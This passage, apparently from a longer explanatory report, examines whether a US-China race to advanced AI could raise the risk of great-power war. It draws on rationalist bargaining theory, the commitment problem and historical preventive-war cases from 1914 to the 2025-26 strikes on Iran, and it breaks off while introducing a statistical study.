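# Great-Power War Risk in a Race to Advanced AI

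## The case for faster AI as protection, and the war objection

Companies and governments, especially in the United States and China, are working towards artificial intelligence that could do most of the mental work people do. Some writers on catastrophic risk want it to arrive soon, partly because they think it could protect humanity from other disasters, including nuclear war. Others fear that the race to build it could start a war between great powers before the AI exists. They disagree partly about whether getting advanced AI earlier would reduce the risk of war more than the race would increase it.

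Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, though usage varies. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define it as AI that matches the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks told Lawfare that the definition "keeps changing". Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many writers treat the two together because superintelligence may follow soon after AGI. Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation could help build a better one, and progress could speed up sharply.

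### The acceleration claim

The acceleration claim is that getting advanced AI sooner lowers the total risk from non-AI catastrophes, because people spend less time exposed to them. A non-AI catastrophe is one that isn't caused by AI systems acting against human intentions. The main examples are nuclear war and great-power war. A war that governments choose to fight over AI also counts.

The argument for faster AI as protection assumes that some dangers recur every year until something ends them, and that advanced AI could end or at least reduce them. For example, as long as rival states hold nuclear weapons, there is some chance each year that they will use them. If both assumptions hold, developing advanced AI sooner would shorten the time people are exposed to such dangers at their current level.

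Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that a superintelligence that reliably did what people intended could advise on the likely consequences of major decisions, help coordinate efforts to avoid war, and counter new biological weapons. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but list more specific ways AI could make war less likely. AGI could help states monitor arms control agreements and make binding commitments. It might be less prone than human leaders to the emotions and mental shortcuts behind some miscalculations. Economic growth might also remove some of the scarcity that people fight over.

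Faster AI could also end great-power war in a harsher way, by giving one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Only one great power would then be left. This complicates the case for acceleration, because rivals can foresee the outcome and have strong reason to prevent it.

### State risks and step risks

The usual terms, "state risk" and "step risk", come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. If nobody can deflect them, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another and does not generally depend on how long the move takes. Losing control of a newly built superintelligence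 is perhaps the clearest case. State risks are a reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly, while step risks create no presumption for or against delay, and the right timing depends on the particular risk.

In an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), an early economic treatment of the subject, one commenter compared the problem to choosing whether to walk or run through rain. In steady rain, which corresponds to a state risk, a runner stays drier because he reaches shelter sooner. If the drops hung motionless in the air, as in a step risk, he would hit the same number at any speed.

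Natural hazards such as asteroid strikes are typically state risks. The argument for acceleration depends on nuclear war being a state risk too, and there is a fair case that much of the risk is, even though it is man-made. Another participant in the same discussion guessed that most of the present danger of catastrophe comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, and little from current research. If so, halting technological progress would leave most of the danger in place.

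Models of AI timing weigh these two kinds of risk against each other. Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), for instance, compares the background risk that builds up during a delay with the one-time risk of switching the AI on, which falls as safety research advances.

*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, reports that he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad, in part because it would bring machine intelligence sooner. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear alongside the summary, thought a big part of Bostrom's reasoning was that the state risks of waiting were low compared with the step risk from AI. Bostrom allowed that speed looks better to someone who cares only about people now alive, since they will otherwise die within a century or so and advanced technology might save them.

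### What Bostrom's 2026 paper adds

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom develops the case from that standpoint, which philosophers call person-affecting. He writes that without superintelligence, humanity faces ongoing existential risk that "looks set to increase" as other powerful technologies emerge. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who can have a dangerous operation now or live with a smaller danger that builds up day by day.

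In his main models, each person faces a constant yearly chance of dying until someone launches AGI. A successful launch cuts that chance to a very low level. Waiting gives researchers time to make the AI safer, but people die in the meantime. For many settings of these models, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

Disease and old age drive that result, and war plays almost no part in it. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from all causes. A reader could therefore accept that an AI race adds some risk of war and still favour speed for the sake of the old and the sick. The acceleration claim is narrower because it rests on catastrophes alone, and Bostrom has not worked out that version. In a preface to the forum edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set aside the question of which timing would minimise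 existential risk and might never return to it.

He does consider that the yearly danger might change, writing that systems close to AGI could raise geopolitical stakes "in such a way as to trigger major war". He takes this as a further reason to keep any pause short once AGI is within reach, since the world would be in a more dangerous period. That follows if the danger comes from the technology's existence, but not if it comes from rival states rushing to build it, because hurrying would then be part of the cause.

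Bostrom himself warns that efforts to change the timing of AI may have other important effects. He applies the point mainly to pauses. For example, a treaty to halt AI development could set off a conflict when some countries accuse others of cheating. The point also applies to efforts to go faster.

### The hidden assumption

Economists have made a formal case for faster technological progress in general. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) find that a "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all technologies advance faster together, tends to lower the chance that a man-made existential catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the danger in the short run. This is because humanity spends less time at each level of technology and gets rich sooner, and richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In the abstract of a later version, which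 appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they write that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is "typically positive and may easily be high".

But they say acceleration can raise total risk if policy fails badly enough or if the acceleration itself contributes directly to the danger. An AI race could involve both. It is also not sector-neutral, because it pushes AI ahead of other technologies and of the treaties, warning systems and military habits that keep rivals from fighting.

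The acceleration claim thus assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that the annual hazard of war does not depend on how states pursue AI. (The annual hazard is the chance that war breaks out in a given year if it has not already.) If pursuing AI faster raises that hazard, a shorter wait for advanced AI could be more dangerous than a longer one.

In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risk, argued that fear of falling behind or being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich a society becomes. This weakens the case that wealth alone will make the world safer, since rich states that distrust each other would keep spending this way. Another commenter doubted the model's assumption that the world allocates its resources optimally, and worried that competing nation-states could "really change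 things".

An AI race, in which rivals each try to reach advanced AI first, is different from fast progress in AI. Progress can be fast without a race, for example if a group of states builds the technology together. Rivals can also race hard but advance slowly because the technical problems are difficult. The war objection is to racing, while the acceleration claim concerns only the pace of progress. Racing and pace are hard to separate in practice, because governments often justify measures that speed up AI as necessary to beat a rival. The Trump administration, for instance, has tied its plan to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race.

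### The objection and its vocabulary

The war objection is that a race to advanced AI makes great-power war more likely in the years before the AI arrives, perhaps by enough to cancel the benefit of a shorter wait. The race could lead to war in four ways. A government that expects to lose may attack while it still can. Nuclear powers may fear that a rival's AI will make their deterrent obsolete, and take dangerous steps to protect it. A state may sabotage a rival's AI programme, and the rival may retaliate. A crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, may become harder to control because leaders have less time to decide and are less sure who is stronger.

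Rendall and colleagues consider all of these serious but also give reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless.

Much of the debate depends on the difference between preventive and preemptive attacks. In a preventive attack, a state strikes now because it expects to be weaker later. A shopkeeper acts on a similar forecast when he learns that a small competitor has secured a large loan to expand, and starts a price war this spring because he expects he would lose one next year. The competitor has done nothing hostile and may never intend to. In a preemptive attack, a state strikes because it believes the enemy is about to strike, like a man in a bar argument who thinks he sees the other man draw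 back his fist and swings first. He has only a second to decide and may have misread the gesture.

Nuclear weapons make both kinds of attack far more dangerous for the attacker if the victim can hit back. A state has a secure second strike when its nuclear forces can survive an attack and still retaliate. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers provide this because an enemy has trouble finding them all. A disarming first strike destroys or disables an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. If leaders believe such a strike would work, the threat of retaliation no longer restrains them. Bostrom has elsewhere called a version of this problem a "safe first strike" vulnerability, which the summary in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* defines as one where powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so.

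Crisis instability is the condition in which each side gains by striking first if it thinks war is near. Even if both sides prefer peace, each may worry that the other will strike out of fear of being attacked, which gives each a reason to strike sooner. False beliefs can be enough to produce this condition, because a government that wrongly thinks its forces are vulnerable has the same motive to use them early as one whose forces are vulnerable.

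### The situation in late 2026

Arms control between the great powers has weakened while they compete over AI. Perry World House (2026), a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. It describes a world of three nuclear "peers", since China is expanding its arsenal alongside the two older powers. China tested a missile in the Pacific in July, and the United States plans a large expansion of its air and missile defences, called Golden Dome. American leaders speak openly of a race in AI. In 2024 a congressional commission on China called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the crash programme that built the first atomic bombs. Rendall and colleagues also quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who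 wrote in August 2026 of the need to "slow geopolitical rivals", and President Donald Trump, who has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge Washington to avoid provoking it into doing so.

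## Why an expected loss of power can make war look rational

Two governments that both see a shift in power coming could bargain over it and avoid a war. Political scientists have worked out when that bargaining fails and a preventive attack can look rational. This depends mainly on how large and sudden the shift is, how much each side would lose by fighting, and how much each can see of the other's preparations.

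### Why war is a puzzle

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war destroys lives and wealth, both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would end in. Showing that one side expected to gain from a war therefore doesn't fully explain it. A full explanation also has to show why the two sides couldn't find a deal that was better for both than fighting.

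Fearon illustrates this with two people dividing $100. They keep the money if they agree on a split. Otherwise they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. Fighting is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that leaves each of them more than $30. In general, suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and fighting would bring losses of cA to A and cB to B whoever wins, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. Both then prefer to war any peaceful deal that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. Political scientists call this the bargaining range, and its width is the two states' combined losses, cA + cB.

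The result needs only three modest assumptions. The two states must agree that each side has some true chance of winning, even if they estimate it differently. They must not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and they must be able to divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thinks the last condition usually holds, because states can compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues.

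That leaves him with two main reasons why rational governments might fight. One is private information. A government knows more than its rival about its own strength and resolve, and it has an incentive to bluff, so the rival may offer too little. The other can cause war even when neither side has private information, and it matters more for preventive attacks.

### The commitment problem

The declining state is the one that expects to lose relative power, and the rising state is the one that expects to gain it. A deal that satisfies the declining state has to include promises about the future. But once the rising state is stronger, it can demand new terms, and no court or police force exists to hold it to the old ones. The rising state cannot commit to not using its future power, so a deal that both sides prefer to war may fail. This is called the commitment problem.

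In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. This can happen even when both sides agree about who is stronger and fully understand each other's aims. The declining state also has its own commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than give way, the rising state would gain no bargaining power, and the declining state would have no reason to attack now. But once it is weaker, giving way will look better than fighting.

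A simplified version of Fearon's model shows when an expected loss of power leads to war. In every period, two states divide a prize worth 1, such as territory or influence. The declining state would win a war with probability p1 if it fought now, and with a lower probability p2 from the next period onwards. The winner keeps the whole prize permanently. War does lasting damage, which lowers the declining state's payoff by c in every period. Future gains count for less than present ones, so a gain of 1 next period is worth d today, where d is below 1. A permanent income of 1 per period is therefore worth 1 + d + d² + ... = 1/(1 − d) today.

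Fighting now is therefore worth:

(p1 − c)/(1 − d)

To find the value of peace, start from the later periods. Once the rising state is strong, it will offer only just enough to make fighting pointless, which is p2 − c per period. If c is larger than p2, the declining state's threat to fight is empty and it gets nothing. The rising state can make up for this only in the present, while it is still weak, and it can concede at most the whole prize. The best peace the declining state can count on is therefore worth:

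1 + d × max(0, p2 − c)/(1 − d)

The declining state attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. Suppose d = 0.9, so a permanent income of 1 is worth 10, and the state's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.2.

| Cost of war per period (c) | Value of fighting now | Value of the best peace | Declining state's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.9 | attack |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | attack |
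| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | indifferent |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | peace |

When the cost of war, c, is 0.1, the declining state attacks even if its rival offers it everything today. Both would do better with a permanent split of 45 to 55, but nobody can enforce one. The split would be worth 4.5 to the declining state and 5.5 to the rising state, while war is worth 4.0 to each if their costs are equal. When c is above 0.2, the declining state can expect nothing from the later peace, so it compares war with one period's prize. It prefers war until c reaches 0.4, where the two are equal.

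Fearon's own inequality omits the rule that a peace can't be worth less than zero. With these numbers, it implies that the declining state would fight whenever its losses from war were below 2.2, more than double the value of the prize. The omission is harmless when wars do little damage, but it matters a good deal when they are very destructive.

Powell (2006) generalized the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem*. The surplus from keeping the peace is everything there is to divide minus what each side could secure for itself by fighting. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single period by more than this surplus. The same condition covers some preemptive attacks. If striking first brings a large advantage, a government that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its enemy, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. The condition also covers disputes over things that are themselves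 sources of power, such as a mountain pass. A state can give these up gradually without a war, but it may fight rather than make a single concession that sharply shifts the military balance.

The exact threshold depends on which state sets the terms of a peaceful deal. In the example above, the rising state makes the demands and keeps everything war would have destroyed. In Powell's version of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers and keeps that surplus, so it has less reason to fight. With the same odds and the same d, the declining state would attack only if war destroyed less than about 18 per cent of the prize.

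### What nuclear costs change

A high enough cost prevents war in both versions. If nuclear war would cost the declining state as much as the whole prize is worth (c = 1), even certain victory would be worth nothing, while peace would still be worth at least 1. In Powell's version, war destroys a share of the prize, and if that share is half or more, no shift in power is large enough to justify an attack.

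This is reassuring only if governments see the stakes as limited. As Fearon points out, the cost term c measures the damage relative to what a state hopes to win or keep. A government that expects to lose its independence has much more at stake than one that expects to lose a province. If the stakes are ten times as large, the same destruction counts as c = 0.1 instead of c = 1, and in the example war again beats peace.

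Leaders usually decide whether to take a step that could lead to nuclear war, and seldom choose directly between nuclear war and peace. Suppose a limited attack costs 0.1 and has the same even chance of success, but might escalate into a nuclear war costing 5, which is five times the prize. The average cost stays below the break-even point of 0.4 as long as the chance of escalation is under about 6 per cent. If a nuclear war would cost 30, the limit is about 1 per cent. These costs are invented, but under other costs too, a government that would never choose a nuclear war can still find it rational to run some risk of one. A few such gambles could add noticeably to the annual hazard of war, which is held fixed in the acceleration claim.

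### When an attack buys only time

The example assumes that a war settles the matter for good, but many attacks would only set a rival back. Suppose victory gives the declining state the whole prize only until the rival recovers and becomes as strong as it would have been anyway. Defeat still leaves the declining state with nothing, and the damage from the war remains. Attacking is then better than peace only if a victor would hold the whole prize for at least eight periods when c is 0.1, or at least sixteen when c is 0.3.

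Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that the theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem unless it obliterates one side. If both states survive and one can start rising again, the distrust that caused the war remains.

An attack may also fail. The decision depends on the chance of stopping the rival's rise, which may be well below the chance of hitting the intended targets. If bombers destroy a laboratory but the scientists rebuild it elsewhere, the raid has hit its target without stopping the rise. To prefer an attack, the declining state needs a chance of stopping the rise above 0.29 when c is 0.1, and above 0.4 when c is 0.3.

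The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning still falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but in equal steps. When c is 0.1 and the fall takes four periods, the declining state attacks at once. If the same fall takes five periods, there is no war, because the rising state can compensate the declining state at each step. But the rising state has to hand over 94 per cent of the prize in the first period and still 70 per cent in the last period before it reaches full strength. It is hard to imagine a government winning domestic support for that bargain.

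The declining state may also have options short of war. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) compares two costly ones, trade barriers and low-level conflict, or "hassling". Hassling changes how power shifts. Trade barriers don't, but they shrink what the two states have to divide, which may weaken the motive for a preventive war.

### Uncertain and hidden shifts

So far both states have known exactly how power will shift, but a government has to guess how strong its rival will be. Even a fairly unlikely shift can cause a war. Suppose the fall from 0.5 to 0.2 might happen next period, and that otherwise power never changes. When c is 0.1, the declining state attacks if it thinks the chance of that fall is above about 22 per cent, even if its rival concedes everything today.

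In this simple version, when the costs of war are low, only the expected loss of power matters, so a small chance of a large fall is as dangerous as a certain, smaller fall with the same expected loss. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) adds a bond market to the standard model and finds that less probable but more extreme shifts are the most dangerous. Higher interest rates on government debt also make war more likely, and the paper finds support for this in data on pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992.

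Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that estimate future power from past and present capabilities and keep updating their estimates. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in standard models, which assume that states can foresee power shifts. How reassuring this is depends on whether the past is a good guide to the future. A government that extrapolates from old trends may stay calm about a slow decline, but it may also miss a sudden one until it is too late to attack.

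Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid power shifts result from military investments rather than from economic growth, the usual example. Because a government chooses to make these investments, the other side has a chance to deter them.

In the example, the two states start evenly matched, and each would lose 0.1 per period from a war. If the potential rising state bargains hard, it keeps 0.6 of the prize in each period, which is worth 6. A weapons programme would raise its chance of winning a war to 0.8, but if it starts the programme openly, its rival attacks, and war is worth only 4 to it. It therefore does better not to start the programme, and there is peace.

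Secrecy can make a programme worth attempting. If the programme stays hidden until it is complete, the rising state gets 0.6 in the first period and 0.9 in every later one, worth 8.7 altogether. It gains on average by trying, even if there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival finds out in time and attacks. The rival can work this out too, so, as Debs and Monteiro conclude, it may strike without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. In the example, it has reason to strike once it puts the chance of a programme at a little over one in five, so it may attack a state that has none.

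A response to their paper, on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, stresses timing. In their model, military investments improve a state's chance of victory only after a lag, which gives its opponent a window in which to attack. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) examines such a window. One state works on a bomb while another gets imperfect information about its progress. If they reach no deal, the watching state attacks only once success seems imminent, because it loses little by waiting while the shift is still some way off. But waiting also makes the outcome depend on chance, since the watching state may find out too late or attack a programme that was nowhere near success.

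Openness helps only if it comes early enough to act on and both sides believe what they see. It can also be dangerous, because a government that learns its rival is months from a breakthrough has a clearer reason to strike than one that knows nothing.

### How well the theory fits

Some statistical evidence supports the theory. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) estimates how strong states could expect to become, not just how strong they were. It finds that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it. However, a pattern across many pairs of states can't show that any particular war began for this reason.

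Individual wars are much harder to match to the model. Fearon doubts that the preventive motive alone produced the war of 1914. He thinks that it made Berlin more willing to risk war, in combination with other causes such as private information. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further and argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so two pairs of states could meet them equally and only one pair might fight. Explaining a particular war would then be like explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, the theory is better for judging whether the danger of war is rising than for predicting a particular war. That is probably enough for comparing a world with an AI race to one without.

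Another objection is that states don't weigh harms and benefits as a single rational actor would. Leaders misjudge risks, and they may gain from a war while others suffer from it. Fearon accepts all of this, but he wanted first to establish when even rational, unified states would fight.

Powell models a divided state in which the faction in power fears losing office. Suppose the faction takes nine-tenths of whatever the country gets, has an even chance of losing office in peacetime, and would have only a one-in-ten chance of losing it after a victory. If each country is equally likely to win the war, no deal can satisfy both this faction and the foreign rival as long as war would destroy less than about 24 per cent of the prize. Domestic politics can therefore cause a war that unified states would avoid, even if the balance of power between the two countries doesn't shift. It could also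 make war less likely, when leaders expect to lose their jobs if they fight.

Rising states can sometimes reassure their rivals. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to give up some sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether its interests conflict with those of a rising rival. In the model, a hostile rising state has less to gain by pretending to be friendly if the declining state practises limited containment. Cooperative behaviour is then more believable and can prevent war even when a large shift in power is coming. This helps when the main problem is doubt about the rising state's aims, but much less when both sides already know that their aims conflict, because even an honest rising state would then be expected to use its new power.

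## What states did when a rival was about to gain decisive power

Governments that feared a rival's rise have talked about attacking far more often than they have attacked, but fear of decline helped start two of the largest wars of the twentieth century. Since 1945, governments have more often held back or bombed a few sites, and the states they bombed when not already at war with them had no nuclear weapons.

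### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia, which had a far larger population, fast-growing industry and an army expansion that would finish around 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had told the Kaiser in 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". In the summer of 1914, after the murder of the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, although Russia was likely to defend it. Within weeks Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

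The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that Germany's fear of Russia's growth was the main cause of the First World War. According to a reader's summary of his argument, *In what chapter is the outbreak of world-war 1 treated?*, the German government thought its relative military strength would peak in 1914, and it attacked France mainly to secure its rear for the war against Russia.

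A review on H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum for international history, treats the idea that Germany fought a preventive war as the standard view. The historian Marc Trachtenberg also accepts this idea, but he finds that Russian and French leaders were thinking in much the same way. If he is right, the preventive motive alone can't show that Germany was mainly responsible for the war. The timing is also a problem for Copeland's argument, because Germany did not attack in 1905, when Russia was much weaker after losing a war to Japan, or in 1912, when Moltke already wanted to fight. This fits Fearon's view that the preventive motive alone did not produce the war.

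Japan declined much faster in 1941, and its rival caused much of the decline. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and the oil shipments stopped. Japan's reserves would last perhaps two years, while the shipbuilding programme that Congress had approved in 1940 would leave the Japanese navy far behind. Japanese leaders could have restored the shipments by giving up much of what they had conquered, but they found that intolerable. They attacked Pearl Harbor in December, hoping for a limited war and a negotiated peace with a country whose economy was many times larger.

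*Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012) discusses Trachtenberg's claim that President Roosevelt deliberately provoked war with Japan because he saw no other way to bring the United States into the war against Germany. Betts finds this claim "hard to take". Whatever Roosevelt intended, the embargo made Japan's slow-building problem urgent.

### The United States and the Soviet bomb

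From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its officials knew that the monopoly would end. The military historian Gentile finds that the idea of striking the Soviet Union before it could launch an atomic air attack became widespread among American planners. Leaders tended to speak of the idea cryptically because it conflicted with the national ideal of never striking first.

Some American officials advocated preventive war more openly after the first Soviet test in August 1949. In 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said the United States should consider "a war of aggression for peace". The Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, who had said he was ready to attack if ordered. According to Time's *Background For War*, ordinary Americans kept discussing preventive war even after President Truman quieted his officials.

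The military balance was then about as favourable as an attacker could hope for. In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to carry them to Soviet targets. The Soviet Union could hit American cities only by sending bombers on one-way flights or smuggling bombs into harbours. But a military committee had reported in 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could meanwhile have overrun much of Europe. NSC 68, the main American strategy paper of 1950, rejected preventive war partly for this reason and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. In a 1953 memorandum, President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. By the end of 1954 his government's formal policy ruled out preventive war.

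Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* concludes that the impulse towards preventive war in these years was much stronger than most scholars had realised. Jervis and colleagues note that he admitted the documents had changed his own mind. Two of the reviewers think he takes the point too far. Jervis also doubts that leaders are as consistent as Trachtenberg portrays them, since they often improvise under pressure. The debate shows that preventive war tempted serious people, but neither president ordered it.

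### The United States and China's bomb

American officials considered an attack in more detail when China was building its first bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) gives the fullest account. An adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon a list of ways to coerce China, including sabotage, a blockade, conventional bombing and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Even their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, a hawk, called overt force "unrealistic" in his covering note. He thought an American attack would carry a strong risk of retaliation and escalation unless the Soviet Union took part or at least approved.

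Kennedy tried to get that approval. In July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman raised the matter with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who said that nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained". Kennedy's officials then talked to the government on Taiwan. In September Kennedy asked General Chiang Ching-kuo whether planes carrying 300 to 500 commandos to a site as distant as Baotou would be shot down. Chiang replied that the CIA thought the operation feasible, and the two governments set up a group to study such raids.

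In 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, became the first civilian official to examine whether a Chinese bomb would matter as much as Kennedy assumed. He concluded that it would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because the United States could destroy China and China could not do the same in return. In April 1964 he finished a second study, on ways to attack China's nuclear facilities. He found that an air raid would need too many sorties, and that a hundred Taiwanese saboteurs could badly damage a plant but not destroy it. He added that Washington might not know of every important site, and that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He thought even a successful attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years, and that China would probably rebuild underground.

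On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided it was better to let China test its bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he agreed the same day. Ten days later his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, approached the Soviet ambassador again, without success. China carried out the test on 16 October. By then Johnson had several reasons not to attack. He was running for election as the candidate of peace, he wanted to avoid a war with China, and the Soviet Union would not help. The historical record can't show which was decisive.

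American intelligence was wrong about important parts of China's nuclear programme. Analysts assumed that the first bomb would use plutonium and mistook the Baotou plant for a plutonium reactor. In August 1964 they predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year. On 15 October CIA scientists revised the forecast to a test within six to eight months, and China exploded the bomb the next day. It used uranium, at least some of it from a plant at Lanzhou. An attack planned around the supposed reactor could have missed Lanzhou, the most important plant.

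Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good, and the aggression Kennedy expected from a nuclear China did not follow. Officials could not be sure of this in 1964, though Robert Johnson had predicted it quite well.

### The Soviet threat to China in 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union considered a similar attack on China, which by then had nuclear weapons. Soviet and Chinese troops had been fighting on their border since March 1969. In August Moscow threatened action against China's nuclear forces, and a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike. In September the Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport, and border talks followed.

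It is uncertain whether Moscow meant its 1969 threat to attack China. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts 1969 as a case in which the Soviet Union "seriously contemplated" an attack, while Burr and Richelson leave open whether it had any real intent. If the threat was a bluff to get China to negotiate, it worked fairly well, but the episode is then weaker evidence that China's small arsenal deterred an attack.

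### Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria

Israel has twice bombed a reactor without a war already under way. In June 1981 it destroyed Osirak, the French-supplied reactor at the centre of Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq had fought Israel in two earlier wars, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built three to five bombs and caused "another Holocaust". The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. No wider war followed, no doubt partly because Iraq was already fighting Iran, which had slightly damaged the reactor in an air raid in 1980.

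Scholars still argue over whether the Osirak raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Such attacks can push a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. Iraq later built a large secret programme. When the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War, it missed some because it didn't know where they were, or even that they existed.

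In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush later wrote that the mission would have been easy for the Air Force, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would create "severe blowback". Israel carried out the raid instead that September. Few leaders condemned it, and Syria bulldozed the ruins to keep inspectors from learning more. Neither Iraq nor Syria was close to a bomb, and each depended on one main site. Fuhrmann thinks this is largely why Israel could delay each programme with a single raid.

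Attackers have also been wrong about what they were preventing. In 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq that overthrew its government, largely to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) classes the invasion as a preventive attack, like the Osirak raid.

### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities for twelve days. Iran had many more sites than Iraq or Syria, and Fuhrmann had argued long before the attacks that this made success much less likely. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged every known enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, on 12 June. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors had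 planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

President Trump said the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Less than nine months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States went to war with Iran again, and Trump has said that one of the main reasons was to stop Iran from getting a bomb. In October, Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) quoted the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, as saying that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities since June 2025.

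However, the agency has not been able to check Iran's stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. Experts quoted in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) said the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still pressing Iran to let inspectors back into the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Researchers at Perry World House conclude that efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and force it to bargain the programme away "have not thus far succeeded".

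The attacks have caused some delay, since well over a year has passed without visible rebuilding. But outsiders now know less about what remains, and the first campaign, which was supposed to settle the matter, led to a second. Robert Johnson predicted something close to this for an attack on China, though the second war came much sooner than the four or five years he estimated.

### Counting the cases

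The fullest statistical study is Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). They collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They included attacks during existing wars as well as attacks "from the blue", as they explain on the political science site Good Authority.

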